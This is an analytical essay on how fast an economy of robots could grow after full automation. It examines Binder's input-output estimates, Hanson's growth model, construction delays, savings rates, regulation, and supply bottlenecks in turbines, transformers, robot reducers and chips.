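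How machines wear out matters less. The official figures assume that wear depends only on age, so a lathe that runs all night loses no more value than an idle one. If wear rose in proportion to use, the rate at emergency use would fall by only about 0.025 per year.

### Results for other countries

To see whether the US data are unusual, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These data are coarser, with only 45 industries, and the results assume free labour. Germany has the lowest rate at 0.39 per year, and France has one of the highest at 0.68. The average is 0.54, the same as the US rate in this version of the calculation.

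The average leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom. Ireland's rate of 1.14 reflects accounting more than production, because multinational companies book profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. The United Kingdom's rate of 0.92 seems to result from a problem with the capital data. Binder found no reliable data for China, the country with the most manufacturing, but expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

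The results make it unlikely that the US figure is a statistical accident. But they can't reveal a mistake in the method, because every country's rate comes from the same equation and similar accounts.

### Production methods for an economy without workers

Existing production methods suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital is cheap. Full automation would reverse those relative prices, so Binder expects the true growth rate to be higher than one based on 2017 methods. His estimates of how much higher use only methods that already exist or that industry has used in the past. They start from 0.68 per year rather than 0.79 because they include construction delays, shortened as far as round-the-clock robot crews could plausibly manage.

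The most reliable gain comes from removing everything that industry provides for its human workers. A mining company without human staff needs no offices, canteens or payroll department, and its trucks need no cabs. Binder went through the tables row by row, removing office buildings entirely and cutting the cost of vehicles and industrial structures by 10%. These changes raise the growth rate to 0.88. Some of the cuts rest on guesses, such as how much legal and accounting work would remain, but robots clearly wouldn't need office furniture.

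Better management would speed up copying a little. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. Research suggests that AI could close about a third of this gap, since the rest comes from location, pricing and measurement error. Good plants are also more productive partly because they need fewer workers, which matters much less when labour is nearly free.

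Equipment would become cheaper and less durable. Suppose one machine costs $100 and loses 3% of its value a year, while a lighter version does the same work, costs $80 and loses 6%. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs $8 a year in interest and wear and the lighter one $8.80, so firms today should buy the durable one. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, money tied up in a machine could have earned 80% a year elsewhere. The yearly costs are then $83 and $69, so firms should buy the lighter one. It is uncertain how far engineers could take this. Binder's upper estimates for each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude's assessment of how much of each design could change, and no measurements support them.

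Cheap robot labour would also lead firms to use more labour and simpler equipment, since under the central cost estimates robots and computers replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. In the central calculation, half of all industries cut their machinery per unit of output by more than half. This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which economists have measured from small changes in wages. A fall of more than 90% in the cost of labour is far outside the range they have studied, and Binder warns against taking the exact numbers seriously.

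US industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed for each tonne or kilowatt-hour. With free labour, the von Neumann rate for the production methods it used in 1947 is more than twice the rate for those it used in 2017. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment could therefore be a better investment for a robot economy than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery.

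Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and used a computer to choose the best one for each product. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the years. Robots and computers always use the 2017 table. An old method includes everything that went with it, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also uses the construction firms and lawyers of 1972. Most heavy industrial products end up with the oldest methods.

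| Production methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, including delays | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing provided for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also better plants, shorter-lived equipment and more robot labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Best methods since 1947 for products measured in physical units, nothing provided for workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
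| Best methods since 1947 for all comparable products, with better plants and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

From these results, Binder puts the maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower end has much better support. The rate of 1.12 is based only on comparing quantities of the same goods, such as tonnes of metal and kilowatt-hours of electricity, and leaving out things that robots don't need. The higher figures are based on comparing many products by their inflation-adjusted value, and a dollar's worth of machinery in 1987 may not do the same job as a dollar's worth today. The top of the range is also above every combination in the table. Binder did not recalculate the effect of shortages of oil and good ores, which may differ when industry uses older methods.

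### Growth rates from simpler models

Robin Hanson reached a similar doubling time 25 years earlier in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), using a standard growth model that does not divide the economy into industries. In the model, output depends on labour, computers and all other capital. Computers only assist people at first, but with machine intelligence they can also replace them, so the supply of labour can grow as fast as the supply of computers.

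In the model, the steady growth rate is

g = (t + αn + γp)/(1 − β − γ).

Here t is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year, population growing by 1.5% and computer prices halving every two years (p = 0.35). This gives growth of 4.3% a year. When machines take over all labour, α falls to zero and γ rises by the same amount, to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. If some work always needs people, so that α falls only to 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

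The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because the two models grow for different reasons. Hanson's result depends on computers getting cheaper. With p set to zero, his formula gives growth of 4.3% a year both before and after machines replace all workers. Binder's economy grows without any technological progress, because doubling every input doubles output. Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, which he considers cautious. His result is also very sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by a fifth, and lowering t to keep growth before automation about the same, cuts the doubling time after automation from 18 months to less than six.

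Hanson also ignored construction delays and wear, both of which would slow growth. He cited his own extrapolation from past accelerations in world growth to show that such speeds were not absurd. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests that the economy could double every month or so once factories can make substitutes for nearly all workers. He reasons that factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months. This is plausible for a single factory with plenty of suppliers. A car plant may produce cars worth as much as the plant itself within months, but much of the cars' value comes from steel, glass and electronics that other companies made with their own equipment. In the two-industry example, the machine makers could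 grow at 1 per year if material were free, but the economy could grow at only 0.67. Long supply chains make the difference larger.

Estimates based on how quickly a robot pays for itself have the same weakness. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a robot that costs $100,000 and earns 200% a year, so it pays for itself within six months. If owners spent all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots would double in about four months. The paper calls this a soft lower bound, because outside investors could pay for even faster expansion until the market is saturated.

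That may be right for the first robots, which can take over existing jobs in existing factories. But once those jobs are filled, more robots need new machines and materials to work with, and the wages that made robots profitable will have fallen. Binder's robot, for example, has a payback time of six weeks. At that rate of return, robots could double every month, but the economy that builds them takes most of a year to double.

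Davidson and Hadshar's initial doubling time for robot factories is in the same range, and Binder lists it among the estimates that agree with his own. The comparison is useful but rough, and their estimate does not trace the supply chain industry by industry.

### Weaknesses of the input-output method

The tables are in dollars rather than physical units such as tonnes, but dollars work just as well if the goods in each category are fairly similar and sell at similar prices. If the price of steel doubled, for example, a car would contain twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but each dollar's worth would take half as much ore and furnace capacity to produce. The two changes cancel, so the growth rate stays the same.

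Many categories mix very different products. "Machinery" can include both simple pumps and some of the most complicated equipment in the world. If rapid growth needs mostly the complicated kind, an average over the category will understate the capital involved. The capital accounts add to this error because they cover only about 70 groups of industries, and every industry in a group gets the same capital per dollar of output. Broad categories could also easily hide a shortage of one special product, such as advanced chips.

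Binder finds a higher growth rate when the economy is divided into more industries. The US figure is 0.61 with 398 industries and 0.54 with 45, though part of the gap may come from differences in the capital data. Even 398 industries are too few to rule out a bottleneck in a product with only a handful of makers.

The official figures may also understate the cost of new capital, because they subtract past depreciation. A ten-year-old machine counts for much less than a new one, even if it still works at full speed. In an economy that doubles every year, almost all machines are new and have to be built at full cost. If new plant costs 1.5 times as much per unit of output as the accounts suggest, the rate in the two-industry example falls from 0.67 to 0.44. The real correction is probably smaller, because old machines often do produce less, and some of the depreciation reflects newer models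 making them obsolete.

The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, though the country imports many of its electronics, metals and machine tools. The tables show what American companies need to make such goods, but those companies may specialise in the stages that take the least equipment. The similar results for other countries are some reassurance, since Germany and Japan make many of the machines that other countries import. Their rates, 0.39 and 0.50, are below the US rate of 0.54 in the same data.

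Assuming fixed production methods leads to errors in both directions. Real firms would replace scarce materials and redesign their factories, which makes 0.79 too low. But the tables describe an economy that grows by a few percent a year, with established suppliers and sites that already have roads and power, which causes an error in the other direction. Leontief's success with steel shows the method can work over five years of ordinary growth, but nobody has tested it on an economy that doubles every year.

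The von Neumann rate is a maximum, and an economy might not come near it. When Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he commented that Binder's analyses show explosive growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Even with full automation possible, governments could restrict robots, or owners could choose to consume more and invest less. Binder therefore goes too far when he maintains that anyone who predicts slow growth is really predicting that full automation won't happen. In his later article, he doubts that regulation would last, since any country that allowed the robots would become much richer within a few years, but this is a political judgement that an input-output table can't settle.

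## Building delays, saving and the start from today's economy

Binder's main growth rate of 0.79 per year applies to an economy in which new equipment starts work at once, nobody consumes anything, and industries are in the fastest-growing mix, which no country has. In practice, factories take months or years to build, people would want to consume part of the output, and the first robot factories would have to buy their machines from today's suppliers.

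### How delays lower the growth rate

The construction lag, or delay for short, is the time between committing materials to a plant or machine and its first useful output. Take an economy with a single product, a machine that makes more machines. Each machine produces a new ones a year, and each new machine takes τ years to start work. The machines that start work today therefore come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. If K(t) is the number of machines in use at time t, then

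dK/dt = a × K(t − τ).

Under steady growth at rate g, the number of machines τ years ago was e^(−gτ) times today's number, so

g = a × e^(−gτ).

The growth rate is on both sides of the equation because the same delay slows growth more when growth is faster. If a is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, g is 0.70 per year. The table gives the growth rate for other values of a and the delay.

| Rate without delay (a, per year) | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 1-year delay | 2-year delay |
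|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

With a six-month delay, doubling machines' productivity raises growth only from 0.70 to 1.13. With a two-year delay, making machines eight times as productive (the top and bottom rows) less than triples growth.

Building delays matter little at ordinary growth rates. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 6% larger after two years, and for an investor who pays 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, the economy grows fivefold in two years, so a factory that takes two years to start work costs, in effect, five times as much as one that starts at once.

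A long delay in one industry slows growth less than the same delay everywhere. If chip plants take three years to build and the economy grows at 0.7 per year, companies have to start building plants today for the economy of three years from now, which will be eight times as large. This ties up a lot of money in unfinished plants, but growth falls only slightly if chip plants are a small part of all capital.

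### How long factories take to build

Binder's example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days. That counts only working days, from the permits to the electricity connection, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. Tesla had received approval to build in July 2018 (Caixin Global's *The Building of Tesla's Shanghai's Gigafactory* (2021)). It broke ground in January 2019, began trial production about nine months later, in October, and handed over its first 15 cars on 30 December (Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019)). Tesla's later Megafactory in the same district also took nine months to make its first product, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

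Most large factories take much longer. The US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers projects completed in 2024 and 2025. Manufacturing projects worth $100 million or more took 27.7 months on average, and those worth $10 million to $100 million took 18.4 months.

Builders spend a project's budget gradually, so most of the money is tied up for less than the full construction time. Monthly spending figures from the Census Bureau show that large private projects of all kinds, excluding housing, have used half their budget about a year after the start. The average dollar is spent about 14 months after the start and about 14 months before completion. The delay in the growth equation should therefore be about half the construction time, as Binder also assumes.

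Chip plants are among the slowest factories to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 plants from 1990 to 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan, while in the United States it rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. TechSpot reports that, according to Herbert Blaschitz of the engineering company Exyte, recent plants have taken about 20 months for a very large one in Taiwan and 38 months for a typical one in the United States.

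The building itself may take less than half of this time. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put up the shell of its first Arizona plant between March 2021 and July 2022 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona*), but commercial production began only in the last quarter of 2024 (Focus Taiwan). Part of the wait came from a shortage of people who could install the equipment (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). Robots with the right skills would solve that problem. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that construction takes two to three years and raising output takes another one to two, with "no shortcuts" (quoted in SemiWiki).

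Extra labour does little to speed up steps that depend on chemistry or repeated testing. Concrete hardens as cement reacts with water, which takes about two weeks for precast parts. Workers have to dry and heat the lining of a new furnace slowly, or steam from trapped water can crack it. A wafer takes about three months to go through an advanced chip plant, so engineers wait that long to see the full effect of a change. They need many changes before most of the chips work.

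Other waits have little to do with how long something takes to make. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers can wait years for delivery because the maker has a long queue of orders. More transformer factories would shorten the queue, so Binder counts only the three months as a construction lag.

### Growth rates with realistic delays

Binder's main calculation with delays assumes that materials for structures wait six months on average and equipment waits one month. The average wait is about half the construction time, so a typical factory takes a year to build. He also doubles the equipment that mines need, to account for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. The economy then grows at 0.59 per year, doubling every 14 months, if plants run day and night with normal stops. If they never stop, it grows at 0.95 per year and doubles every nine months.

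The rate of 0.59 is lower than the 0.68 that Binder's estimates of better production methods start from, although both assume the same plant use. The calculation behind the 0.68 leaves out the higher mining costs and uses a separate delay for each industry, with no time for permits.

Today's slower construction would still allow very fast growth. Structures are about half of industrial capital. If they took 14 months to come into use, as on large US projects, and equipment took about a month, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.54 per year, and the economy would double every 15 months. This rough calculation leaves out the slow start-up of chip plants and heavy industry, but building times would have to be far longer to bring growth anywhere near present rates.

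### The transition from today's economy

The economy would have to shift from services to construction and heavy industry before it could grow at these rates. Restaurants and hospitals can't switch to making lathes, so the expansion would have to start from the few companies that make machines and metals today.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder begins with a simple case, in which a fully automated sector grows inside the old economy. The new sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at rate g, and each year it also receives a share s of ordinary GDP. If a dollar of yearly output requires k dollars of capital, the new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

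t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years.

About 13% of US GDP now goes into physical capital. If all of that went to the new sector, with g at 0.6 and k at 3, total output would double in 4.5 years. With only 0.1% of GDP, it would take 12.5 years. A 130-fold cut in outside investment less than triples the time because the new sector soon funds most of its own growth.

This simple case assumes that investors can turn any part of GDP into the machines they need. Binder's full model drops that assumption and follows 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows, and consumption stays at today's level. Over a long enough period, the fastest route is nearly the same whether the planner wants more electricity or more shoes. It builds up the machine-making industries first and switches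 to the final product near the end.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, grow most slowly because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as a rough measure of the whole economy, since everything takes energy to produce.

| Assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
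|---|---|---|
| Current plant use, no delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Plants run day and night, no delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Plants run day and night, half-year average delay | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |

In his later article, Binder summarises the results as electricity generation doubling in about four years and doubling again in another two. The second doubling is faster because by then the economy has almost reached its fastest-growing mix. He expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Factories might even hire more people while the boom lasts.

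Scrapping existing assets to reuse their materials would not help much. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and the planner in Binder's model may scrap any of them. Even if scrapping wasted nothing, it would bring the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most. People are still using most of these assets, and the largest surplus is in housing, which is of little use for making factories. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, because these goods are less than 2% of consumption.

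The four-year figure is probably optimistic. It depends on most of the economy's plant running around the clock and on a planner who always knows which factories the economy will need years later. Real investors would have to guess, and some would wait to see whether the first robot factories made money. Binder also starts with robots and building methods that already work well. However, he notes that companies may already have moved a good deal of production towards robots and other machinery by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

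### Saving and consumption

The transition also depends on how much of its output the economy invests. The next table shows how long utilities take to double when investment is limited to a given share of GDP. Plants run day and night, and consumption never falls below today's level.

| Maximum savings rate | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
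| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A savings rate above about 70% brings no further gain, because the machine-making industries can't expand any faster. Even a rate of 30% would be a large change for the United States, where gross private investment is about 18% of GDP. At a rate of 20%, the first doubling takes just under six years without building delays.

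Saving matters more after the transition, when growth is roughly proportional to the share of output reinvested. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and people's consumption would double every 20 months. High saving therefore reduces consumption only briefly. In the transition model, people in an economy that saves 60–80% of its output consume more within a few years than they would with low saving, and far more by the eighth year.

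How much people would choose to save is uncertain. Economists often use a formula that Frank Ramsey developed in the 1920s:

g = (r − ρ)/η.

Here r is the growth rate if people reinvest everything, ρ measures how much they prefer consumption now to consumption later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. With η at 1.5 and ρ at 0.1, Binder's range of 0.59 to 0.95 per year falls to about 0.33 to 0.57, which means doubling every 15 to 25 months.

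A value of 0.1 for ρ is high by ordinary standards, but an automated economy might be dangerous. If people saw a 10% chance each year of losing everything to war or some other catastrophe, that alone would add about 0.1 to ρ. The estimates of η come from economies where returns are a few percent a year, and nobody has observed how people save when they could earn 60%.

### Whether growth needs buyers

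A common objection is that factories produce things because somebody wants to buy them, and no household wants twice as many cars every year. *The Autofac Era*, a scenario about an economy with few human jobs, raises a related problem with incomes. In the scenario, the economy still needs people as consumers, and without a large number of them it would collapse and the money for AI would run out. Governments prevent this by paying everyone a basic income, which they fund by investing in private companies.

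Total income does not have to fall when wages do. Every dollar spent on output is income for someone, and in an economy without wages it would go to the owners of machines, land and companies, who could spend it on more machines. In the fastest-growing economy, nearly all sales are between businesses, as when a mine buys excavators and a steelworks buys ore. A slump is possible if owners neither consume nor invest, though returns of 50% a year would give them a strong reason to invest.

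For the first few doublings of output, ordinary human wants may give owners enough reason to build so many machines. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But most people who lack that living standard could not pay for it, so this demand depends on governments or owners sharing the income.

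Binder also expects competition to keep investment high. Suppose two countries start with equal industrial output and could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, after two years the first has more than twice the output of the second, and could use it to make weapons. Companies competing for market share face similar pressure to reinvest. The summary of Binder's interview with Moorhouse makes the stronger claim that restraint that keeps growth low is unstable.

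Military competition is a good reason to expect high investment by hostile states with similar technology. It is a weaker reason where one country is far enough ahead to slow down safely, or where a few governments can inspect one another's factories. An arms race can also reduce growth, since drones and artillery shells use up steel and electronics that could have gone into building more factories. A state that wanted the largest possible army in ten years would build mostly factories at first, but one that feared an attack next year would have to start building weapons immediately.

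### Regulation and slow adoption

Some obstacles would postpone growth, while others would lower its rate. If governments banned industrial robots for five years, an economy that doubled every year afterward would take 15 years instead of ten to reach a thousand times its starting size. A permanent rule that halved the growth rate would lengthen the time to 20 years, and the economy would keep falling further behind an unrestricted one.

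The effect of permits on growth depends on how much capital sits idle during the wait. A company that waits for a permit before buying materials has little idle capital, and it can apply for the next permit in advance. Growth slows much more if finished factories have to wait for approval. In the one-product economy with a equal to 1, adding two idle years to a half-year delay lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.38 per year, so the economy doubles in 22 months instead of 12. The delay would have to be about 117 years to lower growth to 3% a year.

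A limit on the number of approvals would slow growth far more. If officials could inspect only a hundred new factories a year, industry could add no more than that each year, and growth would no longer be exponential unless the factories kept getting larger. Automated inspectors would remove this limit, but only if governments trusted them.

Some evidence suggests that official support speeds up construction. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how quickly the Chinese government approved Tesla's plant. VerWey attributes part of the slowdown in US chip-plant construction to permitting rules. Neither case provides much evidence about an economy that doubles every year, in which neighbours and officials would face new building sites on a scale they have never seen.

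The summary of the Moorhouse interview mentions roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's calculations do not support the claim about heavy regulation, because they assume construction times of about a year or less and none of them includes a limit on approvals or a law that reserves work for people.

Laws of that last kind could matter a great deal, depending on the work they cover. *The Autofac Era* expects some professions to win legal protection from automation. Protecting electricians or crane operators would make human labour a bottleneck again, but protecting doctors would not. Binder thinks such rules would drive investment elsewhere, and that if one US state kept robots out, the factories would be built in the next one. This argument is more convincing for a single state than for rules the largest economies adopt together, because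 a small country without such rules would still need chips and machine tools from abroad.

Even without legal obstacles, companies might be slow to adopt the technology. Binder replies that businesses and consumers adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, and a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* calls the spread of AI extraordinarily fast. But people could use chatbots on computers and phones they already owned. A mining company that wants to automate has to replace or refit its trucks, and may have no reason to hurry while the old ones are still profitable.

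New companies could build automated plants from the start. The formula for a new sector inside the old economy implies that outside funding of just 0.1% of GDP a year would be enough to double total output in 12 or 13 years. Slow adoption by existing firms would therefore mainly postpone fast growth, as long as the new companies could make or buy everything they needed. If they could not build their own power supply and depended on a grid whose owner expanded it by only 3% a year, their growth would soon slow to about that rate.

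## Chips, electricity and robots as early shortages

AI companies' suppliers are already expanding more slowly than the companies would like. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and expect to spend 75% more in 2026. That would be more than $700 billion, or about 0.55% of world output. Five of these companies now invest more than the world does in oil and gas production. Even so, they have to wait for grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and memory chips.

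### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (GW) and about 1.7% of the world total. Their consumption rose by 17% that year, and consumption by those that mainly run AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030.

Data centres account for a modest part of the growth in electricity use. The IEA forecasts that world demand will rise by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, or about 1,050 TWh a year, while data centres will add about 90 TWh a year up to 2030. Supplying them is difficult because each large data centre needs a great deal of power in one place, and soon. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) notes that construction has begun on 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and that 19 of them are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, where the grid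 already has many other customers.

Kauf lists grid connections and new transmission lines among the main bottlenecks, in a timeline of delays of up to six years. The wait is partly due to data centre operators often requesting larger connections than they need at first, and to projects in the queue that will never go ahead. The IEA suggests connecting operators sooner if they agree to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, which can delay the need for a new line.

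Some US developers plan to avoid the grid by building gas power plants next to their data centres. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, but developers have cleared land or started building at only about a fifth of them. The IEA calculates that a reliable plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030.

These plants need gas turbines, which are also scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025. Jaffe (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 GE Vernova had 116 GW of turbines on order or reserved, Siemens Energy 69 GW and Mitsubishi 35 GW. In a single quarter, GE Vernova signed up another 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. It is now taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026). At 3 GW a quarter, it would need almost ten years to deliver the 116 GW.

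Gas turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because a new factory pays off only if demand lasts. In late 2025, GE Vernova was increasing its capacity to 20 GW a year and saw no justification for going further, according to Utility Dive. It expected to have about 70 GW under contract by the end of that year. Some companies have since become bolder. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity (Penrod (2026), *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*), and the Italian company Ansaldo has returned to the US market (Patel (2026), *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod (2026), *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

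Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are in short supply too. Siemens Energy plans to make 50% more by 2030 (Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Over four years, output would grow by about 10% per year, a rate that would double it in about seven years.

### Queues and build times

The time a customer waits for a transformer or turbine is the sum of a queue and a build time. The queue is the time the manufacturer needs to work through earlier orders, and the build time is how long the product itself takes to make. If B orders are waiting, the factory makes Q units a year, and each unit takes b years to build, then

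wait = B/Q + b.

Extra spending can raise Q by adding factories, but it does much less to reduce b. For transformers, *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, gives a total wait of two to three years, though making one takes only about three months. Suppose a company makes 100 transformers a year and a new customer waits 30 months. The customer spends 27 of those months in the queue, behind 225 other orders. The table shows how the wait changes if the company has more factories but the same orders.

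| Transformers made per year | Queue | Build time | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| 200 | 13.5 months | 3 months | 16.5 months |
| 1,000 | 2.7 months | 3 months | 5.7 months |

A tenfold increase in transformer production capacity cuts the queue by 90% but doesn't shorten the time it takes to build each transformer. Engineers would have to change the manufacturing process to do that, for example by drying the insulation faster.

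New factories also take time to build. If a second factory of the same size takes 18 months to open, the company will have filled only 150 of the 225 orders by then. The two factories together fill the other 75 in four and a half months, and a customer who orders today still waits 25.5 months in total. The second factory mostly helps people who order later.

A rich customer can pay to move up the queue for turbines, but this only makes someone else wait longer. AI companies are well placed to outbid others because paying double for a turbine adds little to the cost of a data centre. The IEA estimates that an advanced data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station.

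In an economy that doubles every year, build times are a more lasting constraint than queues. Queues could still hold back growth at first if manufacturers expanded cautiously, because the backlog would keep growing if demand doubled each year while output grew by only 10%.

### Robot production today

Humanoid robots are scarce mainly because they are not yet useful enough for many companies to buy. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2025 production at over 20,000 robots, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Only about 10% went into real-world use, and most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment.

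*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate for humanoids and compares them with other robots.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
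| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for robotic arms is the best guide to the current pace of factory automation, and it shows slow growth. Humanoid production is growing fast, but from a tiny base, and buyers who want a robot for research or publicity may not keep doubling their orders.

Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (Fortune, 2026). The bank estimates that parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. If that is right, Binder's assumption of a $30,000 robot is reasonable. However, the consultancy McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a current range of $30,000 to $150,000. It adds that expensive parts keep sales low, and that suppliers won't invest in special production lines until sales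 rise.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if this problem disappeared. They imagine that at the end of 2027 robots become able to do most manual work, so demand is enormous and money is no obstacle. They also assume that people still run the factories and that the new robots do not help build more robots.

One estimate of humanoid robot production is based on how much past surges in demand sped up manufacturing. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War increased demand, and 2.8-fold a year after demand rose. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase for humanoids would bring production to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

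They also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about ten square kilometres of factory floor, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers. With enough money, a plant might take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although companies could convert an existing US car plant in six to ten months.

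The tightest limit on humanoid robot production is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in the calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

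Denain and Rivière think high demand could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. They call 1.5 to 3 million "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

The 10- to 30-fold increase is a judgement. Over three years it means growth of 0.77 to 1.13 per year, which is very fast for a precision industry. Such growth is more plausible because reducers need neither clean rooms nor the nanometre accuracy of chips, and because Chinese companies have expanded quickly in similar industries such as batteries. But robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would cut the range to about 2 to 5 million robots. Robots that help build robots would raise the range, but probably only after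 the first few million.

If each humanoid worked around the clock and replaced four full-time workers, 5 to 15 million would do the work of 20 to 60 million people. That would add at most 2% to the world's workforce of roughly 3.6 billion in one year. That many robots would still be enough to start an industrial explosion by Binder's figures, since his transition model has only about 20 million robots after four years.

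### The chip supply chain

Robots also need AI chips, mostly in data centres, and these chips depend on a longer and more specialised supply chain. It starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. ASML sold about 50 of these machines a year between 2023 and 2025, and it relies on a single company, Zeiss, for their mirrors.

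The machines go to chip plants, or fabs, which take around two years to build. Advanced fabs then take another year or two to reach full output.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked on top of one another so that data can move quickly. The IEA says that this memory is in short supply and will probably remain so until at least the end of 2027. *The IEA Weighs in* gives a wait of one to two years. In the last step, advanced packaging, manufacturers mount the processor and memory side by side on a shared base. Kauf lists packaging as another bottleneck. A shortage at any stage limits the output of the whole chain, so doubling the supply of processors doesn't help unless the supply of memory also doubles.

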